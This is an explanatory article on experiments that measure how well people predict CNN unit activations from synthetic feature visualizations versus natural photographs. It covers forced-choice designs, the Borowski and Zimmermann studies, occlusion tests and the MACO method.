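# How accurately people read feature visualizations, and how task difficulty changes it

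## Units, feature visualizations and forced-choice tests

A feature visualization is a synthetic image optimized to activate one chosen part of a neural network as strongly as possible. Researchers use these images to find out what each part of an image-recognition network responds to, because training, not a human designer, sets the network's inner steps. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the feature visualization work of 2017 among the field's foundations in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

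A feature visualization can look meaningful without helping people predict how the network will respond to a new photograph, so experimenters ask people for predictions and count how many are right. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on a network's intermediate layers, and most later experiments build on their design.

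### From a channel to one number

Most of the experiments use convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A convolutional layer holds many small filters. The network slides each filter across the image, or across the output of the layer below, and computes how well the filter matches the local pattern at each position. This produces one grid of numbers per filter, called a channel or, in some papers, a feature map.

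Experimenters need one number per image, so they take the mean of the grid. If the channel has $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and $A_{ij}(x)$ is its value at row $i$ and column $j$ for the image $x$, the activation is

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} A_{ij}(x).$$

The mean doesn't reflect where the pattern appears or how concentrated it is. On a 14 by 14 grid, which has 196 positions, a value of 49 at four positions and zero elsewhere gives a mean of 1, and so does a value of 1 everywhere. A small, intense match can have the same mean as a faint texture across the whole picture.

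In the experiments on people, a unit usually means a channel averaged in this way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't trust your eyes* that the word can also mean a single neuron in a fully connected layer. Much of this work has focused on GoogLeNet, also known as Inception V1, which has roughly seven thousand units.

Borowski and colleagues computed each tested unit's activation for all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, ranked the photographs by activation, and took their images from the top and bottom of the ranking. They used the activations from before the step that replaces negative values with zero. The photographs at the bottom therefore have activations well below zero, whereas after that step many might have tied at or near zero.

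### Making an image from noise

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the idea under the name activation maximization. They treated the search for a telling image as an optimization problem with the network held fixed:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert = \rho} a(x).$$

The goal is to find the image with the highest activation among all images of a given overall magnitude $\rho$. Without the limit on magnitude, a program could raise many activations just by increasing the contrast. The problem has an exact answer for a unit in the first layer. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so the best image is a scaled copy of the weights.

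Deeper units have no such formula, so the program raises their activation in small steps. It starts from random pixel values and computes the gradient of the activation, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the activation and how fast it would rise. It changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, rescales the image to the permitted magnitude, and repeats until the activation hardly rises. Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and on patches of natural images (12 by 12). To their surprise, nine different random starts mostly led to the same pattern.

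Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that, on larger networks, gradient ascent alone produces an image dominated by fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a real photograph. They did not fully understand why, but part of the cause seems to be layers that skip or pool positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

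Much of the work between 2009 and 2017 went into remedies. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi penalized differences between neighbouring pixels, Nguyen and colleagues blurred the image as it developed, and Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced small random shifts. In 2016 Nguyen's group limited the search to images that a separate generative network could produce. This method gives the most photographic results, but it is unclear how much of the picture comes from the unit and how much from the generator.

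The main forced-choice experiments adopted the method of Olah and colleagues, which randomly transforms the image to suppress noise. At each of 2,560 steps, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels before computing the gradient. A noise pattern that works only in one exact alignment with the network's grid loses its effect after a shift of a few pixels, while an edge or a patch of fur keeps it. The program reduces noise further by adjusting the strengths of waves that run across the image, rather than individual pixels, and scaling fine and coarse waves to equal energy.

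One image may show only one side of a unit. To get several different ones, the program optimizes a batch together and adds a diversity term to the objective. For each image $a$ in the batch it computes a matrix $G_a$ that records which channels of the layer are active together, regardless of position, and it then rewards low similarity between these matrices:

$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}.$$

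For one GoogLeNet unit, the single optimized image has eyes and downward curves, so a viewer would guess that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse set includes images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggests that the unit responds to fur texture instead. The photographs that activate the unit support this, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. For another unit, the diverse images show cats, foxes and cars. Units like this one, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. The diversity term, which pushes the images to differ, can also add irrelevant details to them, such as eyes.

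Following the gradient downhill instead of uphill gives a minimal feature visualization, an image that drives the activation as low as possible.

Borowski and colleagues found that their synthetic images almost always activated a unit about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs. When they stopped the optimization early, at the photographs' activation level, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful. Newer methods have appeared since 2017, but *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that earlier methods still produce repetitive patterns and irrelevant details when applied to modern networks. Its own method matches the statistics of real images instead of maximizing activation.

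### Photographs as the rival explanation

A much simpler way to show what a unit responds to is to take the photographs that activate it most strongly. A real photograph that activates the unit very strongly, or very weakly, is called a natural exemplar. Finding natural exemplars takes one pass through a dataset. They contain no optimization artifacts, and they are the kind of input the network was trained on. A claim that synthetic images explain a unit well has to mean that they do so better than natural exemplars, or at least add something to them.

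The argument for synthetic images is that photographs show several features at once. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most strongly will mostly be of birds, which also contain beaks, claws, greenery and sky, and nothing in them singles out the feathers. An optimized image should contain only what raises the activation, which here means feathers without the rest of the bird. It might also show whether a unit responds to dogs' eyes or to whole dog faces, an example from *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, adds that the nine strongest photographs may reflect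 only one of several kinds of thing that activate a unit, and that the most informative picture may not exist in the dataset.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualization to an image generator, using features from a sparse autoencoder (a model that splits a network's activations into many separate features). For one feature, the dataset examples had no visible theme, but the optimized images consistently showed diagonal compositions. This leaves open whether seeing those diagonals would help a person predict the feature's response to a new image.

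Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic images and photographs take largely different paths through the layers of standard networks. If so, a synthetic image can activate the intended unit for reasons that seldom apply to photographs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which a search through photographs depends on a finite dataset and may find only weak examples, while optimization produces strong activation but unnatural images. These points don't settle which kind of image people learn more from.

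### The forced choice

In the usual test, a participant looks at reference images that serve as the explanation of one unit. In the most common layout, nine of them activate the unit strongly and nine activate it weakly, and they are either all synthetic or all natural. Two new photographs, the query images, appear between the two groups. One activates the unit much more than the other, and the participant has to say which. Participants need no technical knowledge. Borowski and colleagues told lay people that the strongly activating images were the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which query image would be another favorite.

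Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice. Unlike when people describe the unit, nobody has to grade the answers, and "don't know" is not an option, so cautious and bold participants are comparable. The task is simple enough that *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) also asks an AI model to choose between image A and image B. But *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls human evaluation the gold standard and accepts AI graders only as far as their judgements correlate strongly with people's.

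Someone guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so the first experiment's accuracies of 82% with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones should be compared with 50%, not zero.

The benefit of an explanation should be measured from the baseline, which is the accuracy people reach without a useful explanation. The baseline can be higher than the guessing level because the query images themselves can contain clues. In the first experiment, participants without reference images stayed close to 50%. In the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, where the two query images were copies of one photograph with different parts covered, such participants reached 60%. A participant who knows nothing about the unit might guess that it responds to the main object and choose the copy where that object is visible. With a baseline of 60%, an accuracy of 70% means that the explanation added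 10 percentage points, rather than the 20 we would get by measuring from the guessing level.

Reference images can also raise the baseline. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a control trial that replaces the strongly activating references with images that carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy can still stay above 50%, the level expected if correct answers came only from understanding the unit, because the weakly activating references may be enough to rule out one of the two photographs.

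### Noise in a unit's score, and two kinds of difficulty

The share of correct answers that people give for one unit is its human interpretability score, and it is only an estimate. If people answer correctly with probability $p$ and the experimenter collects $n$ independent answers, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a unit with a true accuracy of 80% and 30 answers this comes to

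$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.073,$$

or about 7 points. Scores anywhere from 65% to 95% would be unremarkable for that unit. Two units with the same true accuracy will often come out 10 points apart, because the standard error of a difference between two such scores is itself about 10 points.

Zimmermann and colleagues chose to collect 30 answers per unit for their 2023 study, accepting an error of up to 10 points per unit. The real error may be somewhat larger than the formula gives, because three people answered each set of images and their answers are probably not independent. Averages over many units are much more precise. The study drew 84 units from each network. Scores in a pilot study varied by about 15 points between units, and with that spread the mean over 84 units has a standard error of less than 2 points. A 5-point difference can therefore be meaningful between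 two networks but not between two units.

"Difficult" has two senses in this literature. The first is the difficulty of the task, which experimenters can increase without changing the unit or its explanation. They keep the same reference images but replace query images from the very ends of the ranking with less extreme ones, whose activations are closer together.

In the second sense, difficulty depends on the unit, and people do poorly on some units even when the query images are as extreme as the dataset allows. Borowski and colleagues inspected their units and found that the easy ones tended to show clear object parts or shapes. The hard ones had reference images with little in common, or features that match no familiar concept. Later studies rank units by a computed score and call those at the two ends the easiest and hardest, regardless of which query images people then see.

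A unit's difficulty can also depend on the form of the explanation. For one unit in the first experiment, four of ten participants chose correctly with synthetic references and nine of ten with photographs. For another, it was the other way round. Some of the gap is probably luck, because each condition had only ten answers and these two units were singled out as the worst of 45.

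## Choosing between two extreme photographs: the first experiment

By 2020 researchers disagreed about how much feature visualizations reveal. Some had used them to build detailed accounts of GoogLeNet's units. Sceptics suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked, or that the techniques for suppressing noise shaped the images as much as the network did. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure how informative the visualizations were. They included photographs as a simple baseline that synthetic images should beat, and were surprised when the photographs did better.

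### One trial

The participant sits in a darkened room, 60 cm from a screen, with their chin on a rest. The weakly activating reference images appear on the left, the strongly activating ones on the right and the two query images in the middle. Each query image has its own confidence scale of 1 (not confident), 2 (somewhat confident) and 3 (very confident). The participant clicks one number to both choose an image and rate their confidence. There is no time limit, but the program records the response time. After the answer, a green box appears around the correct query image.

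On their project page, Borowski and colleagues reduce the question to which of the two central photographs is more similar to the images on the right. A participant can therefore answer by matching colours or shapes, without any theory of what the unit responds to. In interviews afterwards, participants mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations, small local structures and objects. Most had changed strategies during the experiment, and lay participants in particular found the feedback helpful for learning new ones. So the accuracy figures reflect some practice at the task as well as the quality of the explanations.

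To check that people were paying attention, the experimenters included trials where one of the central images was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed 2 of 180 such trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second, so inattention can explain only a few of the errors on the real trials.

### Drawing the images from the extremes

Borowski and colleagues designed the test so that people would do as well as possible. If an explanation doesn't help when the two photographs differ as much as the dataset allows, it will hardly help when they differ less. Success gives only a rough ceiling on how useful the images are, because people might do much worse with ordinary photographs. The group also wanted a result about the network in general, so they tested many units at different depths.

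For each unit, they planned to use the 200 most activating and the 200 least activating of the 50,000 validation photographs. They would divide each group by rank into ten bins of 20 and draw one photograph from each bin to make a set of nine reference images and one query image. The query image always comes from the most extreme bin. Repeating the draw until the bins are empty produces 20 sets per unit. Different participants saw different sets so that the results would not depend on a few photographs, but this also increased the variation between participants.

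After both experiments, the group discovered a bug in their code. The code had used only 110 photographs at each end of the ranking, and had drawn the strongly activating query image from ranks 91 to 110 instead of the top 20. The weakly activating one still came from the bottom 20. This probably made the task only slightly harder than planned, since rank 110 out of 50,000 is in the top 0.22%.

### Experiment I: synthetic images, photographs or nothing

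GoogLeNet contains nine blocks called Inception modules, each of which processes its input along four parallel branches. Three branches use filters of different sizes, and the fourth pools neighbouring values. Borowski and colleagues picked one unit at random from every branch of every module, 36 in total, and added nine more because they looked easy to interpret.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part. Each judged all 45 units under three conditions: with synthetic references, natural references and no references. The two photographs in the middle were different each time. This gives 450 answers per condition, not counting practice and control trials.

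Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors of the mean across participants. Without references, they stayed close to 50%, so synthetic images improved accuracy by about 32 percentage points and photographs by about 42. Participants made errors more than twice as often with synthetic images (18% of trials) as with photographs (8%).

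A simple model makes these figures easier to picture. Suppose that a participant either knows the answer, in a share $k$ of the trials, or guesses and is right half the time. The accuracy is then

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2p - 1.$$

On this model, people knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% of trials with photographs. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real participants are often half-sure. Still, people would have been guessing in about a third of the trials with synthetic images, even under conditions that favour success.

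When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with synthetic images, and they chose "very confident" much more often. A few said that the synthetic images were exhausting to understand.

Photographs helped more than synthetic images in most layers. The lowest and highest modules seemed slightly harder than the rest with both kinds of reference, but otherwise accuracy showed no clear trend with depth. The researchers had expected synthetic images to work better in the lower layers, where units tend to respond to simple patterns such as stripes and colours. They suggest that the diversity term and settings not tuned to each layer may have made those images less clear.

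The experiment included nine hand-picked units to check whether selected examples make feature visualizations seem easier to read than they usually are. Seven came from an overview of especially clear units that Olah and colleagues had published with their visualization method, and Borowski and colleagues chose the other two. People did slightly better on these than on random units, but the difference was not significant for synthetic images (p = 0.18, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 18% of the time if selection had no effect) or for photographs (p = 0.59). An analysis of both kinds of reference together gave p = 0.035, so there may be a small effect. Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking matters little, but with nine hand-picked units and ten participants, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

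Participants also rated how intuitive they found the synthetic images as an explanation of strongly activating photographs, from −100 to +100. The average rating was close to neutral, and individuals disagreed widely. This is a poor result because all three units came from the hand-picked overview. Participants in Experiment II rated the images again at the end, and the average rose significantly for only one of the three units.

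### Experiment II: lay participants and fewer reference images

The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people, and used 80 randomly chosen units from five of the nine modules. It compared four layouts, which showed either one or nine strongly activating images, either alone or with an equal number of weakly activating ones. Each person answered 20 main trials for every combination of layout and kind of reference, or 160 trials per person and 3,680 in total.

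Expertise made no detectable difference (p = 0.44), although the group had expected it to. Both experts and lay people did better with photographs. The F ratio, which compares the variation associated with a factor to the variation left over, was 230 for the kind of reference and 0.6 for expertise. A sample of 23 people can't rule out a small benefit of expertise, but it would have to be much smaller than the benefit of switching to photographs. This result allowed later studies to recruit large numbers of lay people online.

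The layout had a much larger effect. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 72 ± 4% for synthetic references and 91 ± 3% for photographs. With a single strongly activating image, it fell 8 points to 64 ± 5% for synthetic references (the paper's abstract gives 65%) and 18 points to 73 ± 4% for photographs. Adding weakly activating images tended to improve accuracy, as did showing nine images instead of one. Accuracy was higher with photographs in all four layouts.

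People did better with a single photograph than with a single synthetic image, which fits poorly with the usual argument for synthetic images. If a synthetic image isolates a feature that a photograph mixes with others, its advantage should be greatest when viewers see only one image and can't compare it with others. People did better still with nine photographs, probably because they could look for what the photographs had in common and ignore the rest.

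Several participants in Experiment I said they used the weakly activating images, shown on the left, to rule out one of the options. If one central photograph clearly belonged with those images, the other had to be the answer. These remarks led Borowski and colleagues to vary the layout in Experiment II. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* later objected to the whole design because of this strategy.

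### How stable the figures are

Experiment II repeated the full layout of Experiment I, and its result for photographs was almost identical. Its result for synthetic images was 10 points lower, a difference too large for the margins of error to explain. The nine hand-picked units in Experiment I cannot explain it either, because even if participants had answered every trial on those units correctly, the other 36 would still have averaged 77.5%. The reason for the drop is unclear, but the two experiments used different people and largely different random units, and either could have contributed.

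Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison online in 2021, with 260 participants on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used nine of the original units, one from each module. Each person saw only one kind of reference and answered nine main trials. The researchers chose the number of participants to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original.

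| Test | Reference images per trial | Synthetic | Photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, laboratory | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | 10 points |
| Experiment II, laboratory | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | 19 points |
| Experiment II, laboratory | 1 strong | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% | 9 points |
| Online replication, 2021 | 9 strong, 9 weak | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% | 19 points |

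People were more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images in every row, and Zimmermann and colleagues found the same order in all nine networks they tested in 2023. The size of the difference is much less certain. The abstract and project page present 82% as the main result for synthetic images, but this is the highest of the three measurements with the full layout, and the other two are 72% and 65%. Accuracy with photographs varied less, between 84% and 92%.

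### Easy and difficult units

Borowski and colleagues also examined the units of Experiment I individually. All ten participants chose correctly on the easiest units with both kinds of reference. The two groups of reference images for these units tended to show an obvious contrast, such as dogs against humans, food against cats, or round shapes against angular ones. Colour and texture helped with some of the other easy units.

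Two units had only four correct answers, one with synthetic reference images and the other with photographs. The group suspected that the reference images for both units were too varied. They also struggled to identify a concept in the synthetic images, so they did not know what to compare.

The synthetic images for other units gave conflicting clues. For one unit, the correct photograph showed a frog, which could plausibly match either set of synthetic images, because the strongly activating ones contained eyes and earthy colours and the weakly activating ones contained eyes and limb-like structures. The decisive feature seemed to be very small, perhaps just the eyes. Another unit, from the lowest module, appeared to distinguish horizontal stripes from vertical ones. This contrast was surprisingly clear in the photographs, but the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run in random directions.

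People did better on these units than the descriptions suggest. For the frog unit, eight of ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images and nine with photographs. For the stripes unit, seven chose correctly with synthetic images and eight with photographs. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants identified the correct photograph, and that they do not know how participants did it. Their list of what makes a unit hard therefore consists of impressions, which they did not test separately.

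Each count also comes from only ten answers. If all 45 units were equally easy, with a true accuracy of 82% for synthetic images and 92% for photographs, and all answers were independent, each unit would have a probability of $0.82^{10} \times 0.92^{10} \approx 0.06$ of a perfect score on both. Two or three of the 45 units would therefore get perfect scores through luck alone. At least one unit would score four or lower in about 15% of such experiments with synthetic images, but in only about 0.2% with photographs. The unit that people found hardest with photographs was therefore very probably harder than average, but the evidence is weaker for the unit they found hardest with synthetic images.

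### Whether the test favours photographs

Using extreme photographs makes the test easier, which by itself should raise accuracy with both kinds of reference. A more serious objection is that it gives natural references an unfair advantage. The reference photographs and the correct query photograph come from the same end of the same ranking, so they may share much more than the feature that activates the unit. If a unit responds to feathers, these photographs will probably all show birds, and a participant who thinks the unit responds to beaks will still choose correctly. Synthetic images that show only feathers offer fewer of these lucky matches.

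For their follow-up experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues counted how many natural reference images had the same ImageNet label as the query image. They found little overlap, so participants could not simply have been matching labels. But ImageNet's labels are narrow, with separate ones for many bird species and dog breeds, so images with different labels can still look very similar.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two replies. First, they argue that such explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs, so photographs are the right test material. Second, they note that supporters of feature visualization had presented its independence from real photographs as a strength, because an optimized image could show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If that precision helped people, synthetic images should have led to better predictions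 about photographs, but they led to worse ones.

These are good reasons for using photographs as query images, but not for using extreme ones, since most of what a network processes lies between the two ends of the ranking. The group chose extreme photographs to see people at their best, and acknowledges that synthetic images may be less helpful when the query images are less extreme. They said they would test this next, and accuracy did fall sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the photographs less extreme in 2023. The replies also don't show how often people chose the right photograph for the wrong reason.

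The experiment tested only one network and one way of making synthetic images, so a better method might close the gap. In the doctoral dissertation *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics*, Borowski (2022) states the conclusion more cautiously than the original paper's title does. Borowski concludes that people can learn something about a network from feature visualizations, but that other images, such as photographs from the dataset, are also useful and "sometimes even more useful". The dissertation also draws on the 2021 experiment with partly covered photographs, which grew out of comments from reviewers and audiences on the first study.

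## Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

The query images in the first experiment were two different photographs, so a participant could choose correctly by noticing a general resemblance to the references. In their 2021 study, Zimmermann and colleagues instead used two copies of one photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part. The participant has to choose the copy that activates the unit more. If the photograph shows a bird in a tree, knowing that the unit responds to pictures of birds does not help much, because the participant needs to know which part of the picture matters.

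### The claim that synthetic images show causes

The usual argument for synthetic images is that they isolate a feature that photographs mix with others. If this is right, synthetic images show what causes a unit to activate, while photographs show only what tends to be present when it does.

Zimmermann and colleagues had reason to doubt this, because an image that maximizes a unit's activation reveals little about how the unit responds to other images, and nobody had checked whether people learn causes from these images. They therefore turned the claim into a prediction that someone who knows what causes the activation should be able to tell how changing a picture will affect it. For a unit that responds to eyes, covering a dog's eye should lower the activation much more than covering its ear.

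Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a harder test of this kind in 2017, in which people work out for themselves what to change in an input to get a different output. Giving people two changes to choose from is easier to score and to run with hundreds of participants.

### Where the squares go

For each unit, the researchers searched a random half of ImageNet's training set, about 600,000 photographs. They made the query images from the 20 most activating photographs and used the next most activating ones as natural references. The square is 90 pixels wide, 40% of the image's width, so it covers about 16% of the area. Its colour is the average of the pixels beneath it.

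A program tried every possible position of the square and computed the unit's activation each time. If $x_s$ is the photograph $x$ with the square at position $s$, the two query images are the copies at

$$s_{+} = \arg\max_{s} a(x_s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{-} = \arg\min_{s} a(x_s).$$

The copy with the square at $s_{+}$ is the correct answer. This rule produces the largest difference in activation that one square of this size can make, which fits the group's aim of measuring people's best performance. It also makes the main object a useful clue, because the square that lowers activation most will often cover something prominent, while the one that lowers it least will often cover only background.

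Covering part of a photograph might also disrupt the network as a whole, and its responses would then be little evidence of how it responds to ordinary images. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering. The two sets of labels overlapped for 97.8% of the images.

### Five groups of participants

The study used 18 of the units from the first experiment, two from each of GoogLeNet's nine Inception modules, with one from the branch with 3 by 3 filters and one from the pooling branch. Participants saw nine reference images on the left and the uncovered photograph above its two covered copies on the right. In the first experiment, some participants had ruled out an option by comparing it with weakly activating images. Participants could not do that here because all the references activated the unit strongly.

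Each online participant was in one of five groups. The first saw nine synthetic images, and the second saw nine natural exemplars. The third saw five natural exemplars and four synthetic images, since researchers often look at both together. The fourth saw the natural exemplars with everything blurred except one square, placed to keep the activation as high as possible, so that viewers could see which part of each image mattered most. The fifth saw no references and decided from the query images alone.

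Every participant answered 18 main trials, one per unit, mixed with three easy trials that checked for attention. The researchers prepared ten sets of images and gave each set to five people in every group. Of the 323 people who took part online, they analysed the answers of 50 per group who had passed all the checks, which gave 900 main answers per group. Unlike in the laboratory experiment, participants received feedback only during practice. The two first authors also answered all ten sets under all five conditions, to estimate how well someone who fully understands the task can do.

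| Reference images | Online participants | Two experts | Time per trial, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
| Photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
| Photographs and synthetic | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
| Partly blurred photographs | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |

The margins are two standard errors. The paper's abstract gives 68 ± 4% for synthetic images, but the results section and the project page give 67%. Online, the group without references differed significantly from each of the four groups with references (p < 0.05), which did not differ significantly from one another.

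### How much the references add

The synthetic images raised accuracy only 8 points above the 60% that people scored without reference images, or 7 points using the figure from the results section. The 68% score is 18 points above guessing, but people scored 10 of those points without any reference images. Because both groups' scores are uncertain, the gain has a margin of error of about 5 points.

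The knowing-or-guessing model from the first experiment needs a small change here. Suppose that the references settle the answer in a share $k$ of the trials, and that in the rest the participant does as well as someone without references, who is right with probability $b$. Then

$$p = k + (1-k)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p-b}{1-b}.$$

With $p = 0.68$ and $b = 0.60$, the synthetic images settle the answer in 20% of trials. With a baseline of 50%, the figure would have been 36%. In the first experiment, where people without references scored close to 50%, the same calculation gave 64%.

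The gain could be slightly too high because of how the researchers selected participants. Only people with references had to answer a whole block of practice trials correctly before continuing, because the practice trials for the others had no obvious answer. The groups with references may therefore have contained more careful participants. The two experts provide a partial check, because both worked under every condition. They gained 7 points from synthetic images, about as much as the online participants, and 11 points from photographs. However, they had designed the study and saw the same query images in each condition.

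The researchers also tested simple rules that use no information about the unit. Always choosing the copy with the square further from the centre gave 49% accuracy. Choosing the copy whose square hides the less eye-catching region, according to a model that predicts where people look, gave 61%. Choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform pixels, a rule based on contrast, gave 63%.

Another rule was to choose the copy that hides less of the main object. Three of the researchers judged this by eye, and their average accuracy was also 63%, with unclear cases counted as coin flips. Zimmermann and colleagues mention in the appendix that a majority vote among the three would have reached 70 ± 2%. This is higher than the accuracy of any online group, although the rule ignores which unit is being tested. Participants without references did not apply the rule that well, so the references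 still helped the participants who had them. But much of the information in the references was already visible in the photograph.

### Photographs lose their lead

Online participants did 19 points better with natural references than with synthetic ones when the test used extreme photographs, but this advantage disappeared when it used covered squares. This fits the suspicion that natural references had benefited from shared context in the earlier test. When both options come from the same photograph, participants can no longer choose between them by matching the background or overall subject to the references.

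The two kinds of image may still differ in how well they explain a unit. The margins of error allow a difference of about 5 points in either direction, and because no reference adds more than 7 or 8 points, any real difference would be small. The experts did 4 points better with photographs, which is also within the margin of error.

The partly blurred photographs were supposed to combine the advantages of both kinds of reference, because they are real images that isolate the important part. People still reached only 66% accuracy with them, and took longer than with any other kind of reference. So the mixing of features in ordinary photographs was probably not the main obstacle. Participants may have struggled more with finding the same feature in a new picture, or with judging which of two squares hid more of it.

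People who saw photographs also agreed with each other more than people who saw synthetic images did, a difference that accuracy doesn't show. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical answers. Kappa was 0.33 for photographs and 0.14 for synthetic images. If both options were chosen equally often, two people gave the same answer in about 67% of trials with photographs and 57% with synthetic images.

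Two people who are each right 67% of the time, independently, would agree on about 56% of trials. People with synthetic images agreed barely more often than this, so their answers had little in common beyond average accuracy. People with photographs tended to be right, and wrong, on the same trials. Their answers agreed even more with the rule based on eye-catching regions (0.40) than with each other. The researchers suggest that people take more consistent information from photographs because photographs are more familiar. Some participants may also have looked for the most noticeable thing in the picture. Even the group without references had a kappa of 0.28, twice that of the group with synthetic images.

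### Differences between units and between photographs

For most units, accuracy was close to or somewhat above 50%, and the kind of reference made little difference. A few units were much easier. One from the pooling branch of the eighth module seems to respond to yellow and black together, which is easy to spot in both the references and the query images. Accuracy was clearly below 50% for only one unit, from the pooling branch of the second module. Neither its references nor its query images had a recognizable theme. These single-unit results are rough, because 50 answers per unit and condition leave a margin of error of about 13 points.

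Results also varied between photographs for the same unit, and part of the reason is how much the squares change the activation. The researchers expressed this as a share of the activation of the uncovered photograph:

$$d = \frac{a(x_{s_+}) - a(x_{s_-})}{a(x)}.$$

Suppose a photograph has an activation of 10 and contains one small object that the unit responds to. Covering the background might leave the activation at 9.5, and covering the object might reduce it to 4, so $d$ is 0.55. If the unit instead responds to fur, and fur fills the picture, covering one patch lowers the activation almost as much as covering another. The activations might be 9 and 8, so $d$ is only 0.1. Even someone who understood this unit perfectly could find the choice hard.

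The differences varied widely, even though all the photographs came from the top of the ranking. People were more accurate when the difference was larger. Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and the size of the difference, which is 1 when both rank the cases in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was between about 0.43 and 0.60 for units in the pooling branch, depending on the condition. For units in the 3 by 3 branch, it was below 0.25. In the pooling branch, the correlation also appeared when people saw no references. Large differences therefore seem to make the answer easier to guess from the photograph alone, perhaps because they occur when one conspicuous object drives the activation. High accuracy on such photographs is weaker evidence that people understood the unit.

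A square of fixed size can't follow the outline of an eye or a beak, so it may cover several features at once or only part of one. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how precisely their test can probe causes. They also tested only one network and one way of making synthetic images.

### MACO and newer networks

The method that produced those synthetic images works much less well on more recent networks, where the images are often full of fine-grained noise. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) propose a replacement called MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They test it on people with a version of the occlusion task.

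Any image is a sum of waves of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). In the older method, the program adjusts both. Fel and colleagues applied this method to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of small patches, and got images with far more energy in the fine waves than real photographs have.

MACO prevents this by fixing the magnitudes. The program computes the average magnitude $r$ of every wave over the photographs in ImageNet, and then adjusts only the phases $\varphi$:

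$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\!\left[a\!\left(\tau\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ is a random crop with some added noise. The program searches for phases that activate the unit strongly on average over these random changes. It fixes magnitude rather than phase because research on human vision suggests that people recognize objects mainly by phase. With magnitude fixed, the program has half as many values to optimize and needs only two kinds of random change, compared with ten in the older method.

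Fel and colleagues also add a transparency mask. During the optimization, the program adds up the size of the gradient at each pixel. The mask makes pixels with a low total transparent, because they had little influence on the activation, so the viewer can concentrate on the rest.

By several computed measures, MACO's images are closer to real photographs than those of the older method. Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image may not be a good explanation. If a network relies on some unnatural pattern, an image with natural frequencies may fail to show it. Removing the mask, the random crop and the noise made MACO's images activate their output units more than twice as strongly, but also made them less natural by the same measures.

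### Testing MACO on people

The study recruited 191 people online in September 2023 and had four groups. One saw images from the older method, one saw MACO images with the mask, one saw MACO images without it, and one saw no visualizations. References came in sets of four instead of nine. All participants answered questions about two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer (ViT).

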